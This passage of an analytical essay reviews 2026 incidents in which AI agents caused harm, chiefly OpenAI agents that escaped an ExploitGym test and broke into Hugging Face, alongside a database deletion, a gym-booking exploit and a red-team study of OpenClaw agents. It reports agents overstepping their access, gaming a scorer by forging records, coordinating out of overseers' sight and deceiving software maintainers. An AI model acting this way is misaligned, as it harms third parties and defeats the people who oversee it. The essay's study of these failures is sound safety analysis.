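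When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and may simply produce a plausible one, but this account fits what the agent did. If it is accurate, the agent made a mistake, and its excessive access made that mistake disastrous. This wasn't specification gaming, since deleting the live database didn't satisfy even the literal wording of the task.

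Crane had also given the agent written rules, and Cursor had instructed it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems receiving an agent's commands must enforce the limits. The case supports him, because a token limited to domains would have stopped this deletion even if the agent had ignored every rule.

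Both companies got their data back because someone else held a copy that the agent couldn't delete. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform and restores one every night to check that it works. He reviews Terraform's plans himself, and his agents no longer run its commands. These changes limit what the model can destroy and make the damage easier to undo, but they don't make it more careful.

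### A place on a waiting list

In August 2026, an agent caused trouble over an even smaller job, booking gym classes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* relays a report by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, about Andrew, who works for an AI company. He found the booking a chore and gave it to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw and booked him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

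Andrew then wanted to move up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent found that the booking software let any customer cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. It told Andrew that he had moved from fourth place to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it said it couldn't and that they would have to rejoin the list themselves. At his request, it reported the flaw to the software's supplier.

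The agent described removing one person from a waiting list, although some reports said it threw someone out of a class. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, also describes it as a removal from the waiting list. The only known loss is that person's place on the list. The story rests on Andrew's account and the agent's messages to him, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* treats the use of the flaw as an allegation.

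The Directorate and Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, both link the incident to specification gaming. The label fits because Andrew did move up the list, but by a method he would never have approved. Accounts differ on whether he told the agent to move him up or only asked whether there was a way. If he only asked, the agent also mistook a question for an order. Excessive access played a part too, since the software gave every customer power over everyone else's bookings, a flaw few customers would have gone looking for.

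The Directorate advises people to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would not have helped here, because booking a gym class is a low-risk task. The danger came from the agent's method, which affected someone who had nothing to do with Andrew or his agent. The Directorate also recommends that a person approve an agent's actions where they may involve third parties, which would have worked better. Zhu explains that a list of prohibitions can fail because nobody can predict every route a capable agent might find, but a person checking a plan can easily see the problem once it includes cancelling someone else's booking.

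The same behaviour could do much more damage elsewhere. If an agent treated a hospital's waiting list this way, a patient might lose an operation.

### Agents that strangers could instruct

The DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and gym cases became news because something had gone wrong, so we can learn little from them about agents whose work went unreported. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave.

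Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, with permanent storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers let them run any command on their machines and edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it.

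Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases and count at least ten significant security breaches. In many of these, the agent obeyed someone who had no authority over it. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him the details of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a social security number but then disclosed the entire email that contained it, including bank and medical details that the researchers had planted there.

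In another case, Shapira, who was not Ash's owner, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, and she approved this twice. The reset cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. The team had effectively left Ash able to wipe its own software but not to delete one email.

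Some harmless requests also had lasting effects. A researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and checking whether it was out of date. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping, then declared the job complete. When a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages, the agents kept going for about an hour before they ended the exchange themselves.

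The failures happened mostly because agents with very broad access misjudged whom to obey and what their actions would affect. The actual losses were minor: some computing time, a few disclosed messages and the work of reinstalling an email program. In a company's live systems, the same failures could expose customers' medical records.

Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. Twenty people tried to break the agents, in a setup that ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people reach an agent through channels such as Discord. Surprisingly, the agents rarely used the features that let them act on their own, and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. Agents like these can do harm without pursuing any goal of their own very hard, because anyone who persuades them can use their access.

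### The same model with different stakes

A simple calculation shows how much difference reach makes. All the figures in it are invented. An agent does a job 1,000 times, and on each run there is a 0.1% chance that it destroys the data it is working on. Its expected loss is

L = N × p × V × (1 − r)

where N is the number of runs, p is the chance of a destructive action on each run, V is the value of the data it can destroy, and r is the share of that value people can recover. With N at 1,000 and p at 0.1%, the agent destroys something once on average.

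| What the agent works on | p | V | r | Expected loss over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test copy | 0.1% | $1,000 | 90% | $100 |
| A live database without backups | 0.1% | $2 million | 0% | $2 million |
| The same database, with a model ten times as reliable | 0.01% | $2 million | 0% | $200,000 |
| The same database, with good backups | 0.1% | $2 million | 99% | $20,000 |

With the same model, the expected loss is 20,000 times as large for the live database without backups as for the test copy. Good backups reduce the loss more than a tenfold improvement in the model does, which is encouraging for a company that can't retrain the model but can copy its own database.

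The figure of $2 million is right only if every run has a database to destroy, as when a software supplier runs the agent once for each of 1,000 customers. If all the runs use one database that nobody can restore, the company can lose it only once. The chance of losing it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the expected loss is about $1.26 million.

An average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. Suppose the 1,000 customers each have their own database and the agent fails independently on each run. The supplier should expect to lose one database, or perhaps two or three. But if a single faulty update with a 0.1% chance of occurring causes all the failures, the supplier will usually lose nothing and will occasionally lose all 1,000 databases at once, worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $2 million either way. Only the shared fault could ruin the supplier and harm all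 its customers on the same day, so running many copies of one agent is a risk in itself.

Recovering the data does not undo all the harm. PocketOS got everything back, but its customers still had a chaotic Saturday. A fuller calculation would also count each hour that a system is out of action. At Knight Capital, the damage grew by the minute, so its size depended almost entirely on how quickly someone stopped the program.

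When the goal is trivial, there is also little benefit to set against the risk. An agent that books gym classes saves its user a few minutes a week, which hardly justifies giving it control of their bank account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, applies similar reasoning to organisations. TechInformed lists privilege, meaning the access an agent holds, among the five areas of risk the guidance covers. For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering other solutions as well, including dropping low-value work.

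People still grant agents too much access, mostly because it is convenient. Grigorev combined two systems to save a few dollars, and Crane's token had full powers because that was the easiest kind to create. Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to grant more access to grow, because restricting an agent's access also makes it less useful, and companies with more capable agents will have stronger commercial reasons to let them do more.

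### When reach does not stay as granted

The calculation assumes that an agent working on the test copy can destroy only the test copy. That assumption was false at PocketOS. The job was in the staging environment, so it would have belonged in the low-harm row of a table like the one above until the agent found the token.

A small chance of such an escape changes the result completely. Suppose that one in twenty of the destructive actions meant for the test copy hits the $2 million database instead. The expected loss is then

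0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,095

which is about a thousand times the original $100. Nearly all of the risk now comes from access that doesn't appear on the list of what the agent may use. A company can reduce it by searching its own files for stray passwords, and by keeping test systems where no password for the live ones will work.

The chance of a destructive action also depends on what the agent is able to do. Ash wiped its email setup partly because it had no way to delete one message. An agent that can't finish its job by the permitted route may look for another, so a restriction can sometimes lead it to take a more drastic action. This is a reason to choose restrictions carefully and to let the agent stop and report failure, rather than to give it unlimited access.

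Stix and colleagues accept that limits on affordances and permissions may not hold against much more advanced systems, which could persuade people to grant them more access or find ways around the limits. Agents don't need to be superintelligent to begin doing this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of a test environment that was supposed to contain them, so anyone judging by the access OpenAI had granted would have badly underestimated the damage they could do.

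## The Hugging Face attack and other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. Nobody asked the agents to attack a company, and they could gain only a passing score.

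Three detailed accounts of what the agents did came out within six weeks. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and gave an outside view based on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations study the risks of advanced AI.

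### Tasks with no honest solution

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In one, the flaw affects only output that the program discards, so an agent can't learn anything from it. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This is lower than the paper's estimate, possibly because an agent can sometimes find the right flag without using the intended flaw.

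The agents rarely gave up on these tasks. When they began talking to one another, 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Time may explain some of the difference, because agents became more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. But the pattern is what one would expect if agents break rules when they have almost nothing to lose, as in the invented example of a task with a one in 100,000 chance of success.

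### From asking for help to attacking a company

OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task found it could leave short notes where other agents would see them, and it asked for ideas. Six hours later, according to Wijk and colleagues, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages.

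By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, divided up the work and let one another veto risky steps. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. An agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger budget, sent out hundreds of assignments. Nobody had designed this organisation, although OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool.

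Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine the record of their work and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Nearly everything they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this second check, which OpenAI was not using.

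The agents reached the internet, and then Hugging Face, by combining software flaws with login details that people had left exposed online. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents active on the board during that period, more than 90% took part, and the total reached about 700.

That is a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched, only 3.5% if there were 20,000. But most of the others never used the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. Agents that came across an attack in progress usually joined it.

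### Why the agents wanted access

Hugging Face stores data from many AI tests, and the agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list every motive it found.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
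| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

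Unlike Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face's investigators treated the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Schneier (2026) quotes their technical reconstruction in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. The two motives are hard to separate, because an agent searching the records of earlier runs might want either the answer or clues about how the scorer had judged it. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing because they could read what the agents wrote as they decided what to do, while Hugging Face was working from a log of about 17,600 actions.

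Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. One of the main coordinators reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had plenty of budget left.

Concern for their own scores doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, either. Some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, so that others could learn from the results. One had a very large budget left and hesitated to give up its chance of passing. Other agents urged it on, and it eventually wrote that its own prospects were perhaps near zero already and that the sacrifice was rational. An agent that cared only about its own score might accept this reasoning, but it would have no reason to make an effort to help the others. Many agents made that effort, sharing discoveries that brought them no clear benefit. Their training in teamwork is a plausible explanation,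 though the outside investigators did not examine it.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it chose the dates they would cover, agreed with them on the seven questions they would answer, and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

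The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and too little time to read them all. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

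The figures for how many agents were on the board and how much they wrote are fairly reliable. OpenAI supplied a copy of the board's messages, and when the researchers traced a random sample of 100 to their senders, well over 95% came from agents whose transcripts they had. The table of motives is much less reliable, because it depends on Sol's judgment and the researchers had no time to check it carefully.

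### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that they or their peers were doing something unintended, and found none that concluded the attack was allowed. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

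Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third agent complied.

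No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people. About 7% of the transcripts contained records altered by agents, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scorer.

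At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents seem to have misjudged what their commands would delete, and a clearer warning about the consequences might have prevented those accidents. Such a warning would probably not have helped much here, because the agents could already state the limit they were crossing.

### What the agents reached and what they left alone

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 workers, or processing units, in Hugging Face's live data service. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They altered one private repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposed change never went into use.

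The known losses are small compared with that access. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that its published software was clean. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the company, the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that the agents had stolen no critical data. Hugging Face has an interest in reassuring its customers, but OpenAI's more detailed report doesn't contradict these statements.

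Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do. This fits the motive of passing the test, since deleting the company's data would not have helped. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed to leave out the question of whether the agents would have deleted the data if that had helped.

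The attack probably fell short of serious harm, although Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists while its own staff worked around the clock. But the agents could run commands on the company's live servers and held its cloud credentials, which was enough access to cause serious harm in an afternoon.

### How the attack ended

OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't mentioned any time when many of them would run out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

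Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, had noticed the intrusion. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked their requests. For a while, the defenders worked under tighter restrictions than the agents that had attacked them. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

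OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff linked suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought down an internal service. OpenAI then found signs of a serious break-in, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling such incidents understood what the agents' messages meant.

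OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. An alert triggered by another intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, led to the discovery. The company stopped the ExploitGym tests, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it shut down another version in the same family, which it had missed.

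People regained control, and the agents made no coordinated attempt to stop them. Some of the agents that remained after 13 July noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked and waited. But a week's delay would matter a great deal if agents were destroying data.

### What OpenAI supplied and what the agents gained

OpenAI gave the agents considerable hacking skill and tasks that called for it. Some had budgets large enough to run for days, and thousands of others worked at the same time. OpenAI had also turned off its *classifiers*, programs that block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use with normal safeguards, accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, neither model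 was a version trained to help with anything a user asks, so both might still have refused some requests with the classifiers off.

The agents gained most of their access on their own. OpenAI hadn't given them open internet access, a way to talk to one another or any credentials for Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says its ordinary products are much better protected. After the attack, it built a test of how often a model compromises computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript OpenAI tested it on.

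These are the company's own early results, and "can fall" describes a favourable case. If they hold up, instructions can apparently make misbehaviour far rarer, though they can't rule it out. In the PocketOS case, written rules failed to stop the agent.

A hundredfold reduction also protects less when so many agents are running. One per cent of 700 is still seven agents, and a single agent found both the login details and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. But most of the others joined because one agent had already made a breakthrough, so the attack might never have grown if only a handful had been willing to break the rules.

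### Ordinary tasks in training

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so it is unsurprising that they thought of hacking something else, and one could object that this case is not evidence about trivial goals. But OpenAI found similar behaviour during training, in jobs unrelated to security.

In May, an agent needed online documents to complete a spreadsheet but had no internet access. It tried to get access by compromising an internal service, but failed. Another agent was told to write a post on a mock social media site and make the post's update time show a particular moment. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent explored its surroundings, found a way to take full control of the machine, and changed the time.

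The agent had a trivial goal, which concerned the time shown on a practice post. The consequences were also trivial, because the machine existed only for training. But the agent received a reward for what it had done, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack.

Alparslan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in OLMo-3, which gave power-seeking answers less often as reinforcement learning went on. The tasks may explain the difference. OpenAI's models had tools, some of their assignments were broken, and their score went up when they found a way around the obstacle. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies measured different things in very different models.

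### Breaches at other companies

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in July that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

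When a test is misconfigured, an agent may attack a real organisation that it believes is part of the test. Such breaches are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack that agents knowingly ignore limits, but the difference hardly matters to the organisation attacked.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes the allegation as more than 80 escapes from containment. But a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and nobody has published the number of test runs needed to calculate a rate.

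The complaint also covers incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a library of shared software. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports another claim that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

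One of the alleged incidents took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. An agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people intervened. This response was much faster than in the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI took a week to discover its part, but still much too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

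### Reading the test results

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in one set of 122 runs. All of them occurred in just 10 runs, about 8% of the total. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%, even if the runs were independent.

The Institute also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated setting, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

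Astra's rate is more than four times as high, but some or all of the difference may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness to break the rules. The test counts completed attacks, so a model that attempts them just as often but succeeds more often will have a higher rate. Greater skill and greater willingness both increase the possible damage, but they call for different remedies because a developer can try to train a model to respect limits without making it less capable.

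These percentages don't measure the risk from everyday tasks such as booking a gym class, because the tests gave models an opportunity to misbehave and removed protections that customers normally have. If Astra's rate also fell a hundredfold with those protections in place, it would be about 0.3% of runs. This is only a rough illustration, because OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction on a different test. Most everyday tasks also give an agent much less reason to attack anything.

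The rates apply more directly to agents run without the usual protections. Criminals may run downloaded models this way. AI companies also do so when they train and test new models, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

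## Whether the 2026 incidents support the analogy

An analogy applies a conclusion about one case to another. It works if both cases share the features that the conclusion depends on, even if they differ in other ways. For example, a drug that poisons rats may well poison people whose bodies break it down in the same way, despite the other differences between rats and people.

The paperclip story has two conclusions. The first is that an agent with a harmless goal may choose harmful means without any malice. This requires only that harmful means are useful for the goal and that the agent gives too little weight to any reason against using them. The second is that humanity dies, which also requires superintelligence, practically unlimited resources and the failure of everyone who tries to stop the machine. An incident can therefore support the first conclusion without supporting the second.

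### What the attack shares with the story

| Feature | Paperclip story | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make paperclips | Pass a hacking test |
| Means | Seize all available matter | Break into a company with stolen credentials |
| Malice | None | No sign of any |
| Other values | None | Some, usually too weak to stop an agent |
| Prospects without drastic action | Nearly certain success | Close to none on most of the tasks the agents discussed |
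| Ability | Far beyond any human | Expert at hacking, careless about traces |
| Resources | Everything within reach | OpenAI's computers, until the agents' budgets ran out |
| Can people stop it? | No | Yes, once they know about it |

The attack matches the story well on goal, means and malice, but poorly on power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from a technology think tank, counts the attack as an early case of an AI system going rogue, but points out that the agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could still stop them all by switching off those computers.

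Bostrom's machine takes drastic action after it has almost certainly succeeded, whereas most of these agents had almost no chance of passing honestly (see the row on prospects). Like the machine that keeps recounting its paperclips, they carried on for days after they had the correct flags, but they saw disqualification by a second check as likely, not as a remote possibility. The attack is therefore good evidence that agents may take drastic steps when honest work looks hopeless, but poor evidence that an agent would do the same to make a near-certain success slightly more certain.

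The agents also held back in ways that a pure maximizer would not. One vetoed a plan to deceive a researcher by email, although the plan might have gotten them a useful dataset. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* adds that every destructive cloud command the agents issued ran in "dry run" mode, which shows what a command would do without executing it. The dry runs are weaker evidence of restraint than the veto, because deleting Hugging Face's data would not have helped the agents pass the test.

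### Hacking agents that hacked

The computer scientist Cal Newport sees nothing rogue in this behaviour, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and the systems taking it are meant to get round network restrictions and break into servers. In his first comment on the attack, Newport noted that the test's designers had often seen agents succeed by exploiting a flaw other than the one provided. He took this as a sign that language models are unpredictable.

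This explains where the agents' skill came from, but not why they used it on Hugging Face. The instructions ruled out other routes to the flag, and agents wrote that the attack was out of scope before they joined it. During training, OpenAI's agents had also tried to break into systems to complete tasks involving a spreadsheet and a practice social media post, although nobody had asked them to hack anything.

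Newport explains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that a control program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats this, sometimes for days. The model learned to produce text that could plausibly occur in its training data, so its plans may be plausible without being acceptable. A junior engineer knows that stealing the answers defeats the purpose of a security test, but a model may produce that step because it is a plausible one. Newport compares such an agent to a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. The owner should not complain that the dog went rogue if it jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars.

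The dog analogy suggests scattered error, and some agents do fail that way. The attack looked much more like consistent error, because nearly all the agents active on the message board during the main assault joined in, and most of what they did served one purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had built solvable versions of many impossible target programs and were trying to get OpenAI's package store to deliver these instead of the originals. The dog analogy does not account for this attempted substitution. Newport also treats training after the imitation stage mainly as a crude attempt to correct the model's manners, but reinforcement learning rewards success, and OpenAI had rewarded at least one agent for taking over a machine.

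In his Cybernetic Forests essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio objects that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 independent systems, when it really means one model run 1,200 times. (There were two models, but nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one of them.) He is right that 700 agents joining the attack are not 700 separate pieces of evidence about how AI systems behave. But being copies also makes the agents more dangerous, because if one has a disposition, all the others probably have it too.

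Newport also points out that Tesla's driving software, the protein model AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, have never gone rogue. This is a good argument for building specialised systems where they are sufficient, but it doesn't count against the paperclip analogy. AlphaFold can output only protein structures, so it couldn't break into a server even if doing so would help with its task.

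Newport's best argument is against the evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* cites research showing that a model's written reasoning sometimes has little to do with how it reached its answer. Other research has found that models write more about AI running amok when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems, because their training data contains so many such stories. A quoted line such as "We should not" may therefore be a familiar trope rather than a genuine reservation.

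That is a good reason not to read the notes as confessions, but one can still judge them by whether they predict what agents do. A commenter on Newport's essay suggests asking whether the agents would have behaved differently if they had not believed that the scorer would check their methods. They very probably would have, since forging records of their own work makes sense only if they expected a check. For the comparison with the paperclip machine, what matters is that the agents had the information about the limit and that it rarely stopped them. They need not have felt guilty, since that machine could also state that people disapprove of what it is doing.

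### A failure of engineering

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that basic engineering practices would have "perfectly prevented" the attack. In her view, talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI escape responsibility while advertising its models as unstoppable. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, agrees that OpenAI failed to monitor its agents or prepare for unauthorised activity. Switching off the models' safeguards may have been necessary for the test, but OpenAI should then have isolated the network more strictly, limited the agents' resources and stopped runs automatically when they crossed a boundary.

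Khlaaf's account of what went wrong is convincing. OpenAI had several warnings, and it left its agents largely unattended. But the attack required both poor containment and bad behaviour. It would not have happened if the agents had been better isolated, or if they had stopped at the edge of their assignment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents try to escape in one run out of ten and the test environment stops 99 of every 100 attempts. One run in 1,000 then ends in an escape. Making attempts ten times rarer reduces this to one in 10,000, and so does improving the environment so that it stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

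Small security gaps matter more when an agent is persistent. If each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of finding a gap, an agent that tries once will almost never get out, but an agent that tries 5,000 times will get out more than 99% of the time. A test environment that is adequate for ordinary software may therefore be inadequate for a persistent agent. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That expectation is about later attacks, so it does not contradict Khlaaf's view of this one.

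Agents' bad behaviour has human causes too. Justin Cappos, a computer security professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless someone explicitly trains them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to impose controls voluntarily. OpenAI can be to blame even if the agents behaved badly, since it both trained them and built the system meant to contain them.

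Recorded Future takes a sensible middle position. It finds no evidence of human-like intent or of an independent, malicious objective, but it also refuses to call the attack a harmless laboratory accident. An agent told to "resolve a customer issue" might also, without malice, use restricted data or accept a contract on the company's behalf. Although Recorded Future is arguing against hype, this is very close to the first conclusion of the paperclip story.

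### Loud and old-fashioned

According to The Next Web, several security researchers thought the attack was far from brilliant and that its techniques were ones any capable human team would use. Kyle Ryan of the security start-up Pensar called the agents "insanely noisy" and said the break-in was more a failure of defence than an exceptional attack. Hugging Face's tools had combined the activity into a single warning but did not flag it urgently enough for a person to respond in time. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said some other accounts the agents reached had simply been left open.

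The agents' persistence impressed the researchers most. Most of the agents' recorded actions failed. The article compares the agents to a bear that tries every cooler on a campsite and needs only one to open. The phrase "old techniques" is slightly too dismissive, because the agents exploited at least one previously unknown flaw in the software OpenAI used to fetch packages.

This is strong evidence that the agents were not superintelligent, because a system that planned far better than people would not have left so many traces for them to find. But it doesn't show that the agents chose their means differently from the paperclip machine. It also gives more reason to worry about bounded harm, because many agents can carry out an attack of this size if it needs only persistence and some exposed passwords, rather than genius, which few agents have.

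It is also risky to rely on agents being noisy. Nico Waisman, the security chief at XBOW, observed that the agents had no reason to be quiet, since nobody had asked them to be. Other agents have been more careful. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes one in a UK AI Security Institute test that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. On an old German-language wiki, OpenAI agents imitated an administrator by using an account name with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Both tricks were aimed at deceiving people, which the Hugging Face agents mostly didn't try to do, and neither requires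 superhuman intelligence.

### The word "rogue"

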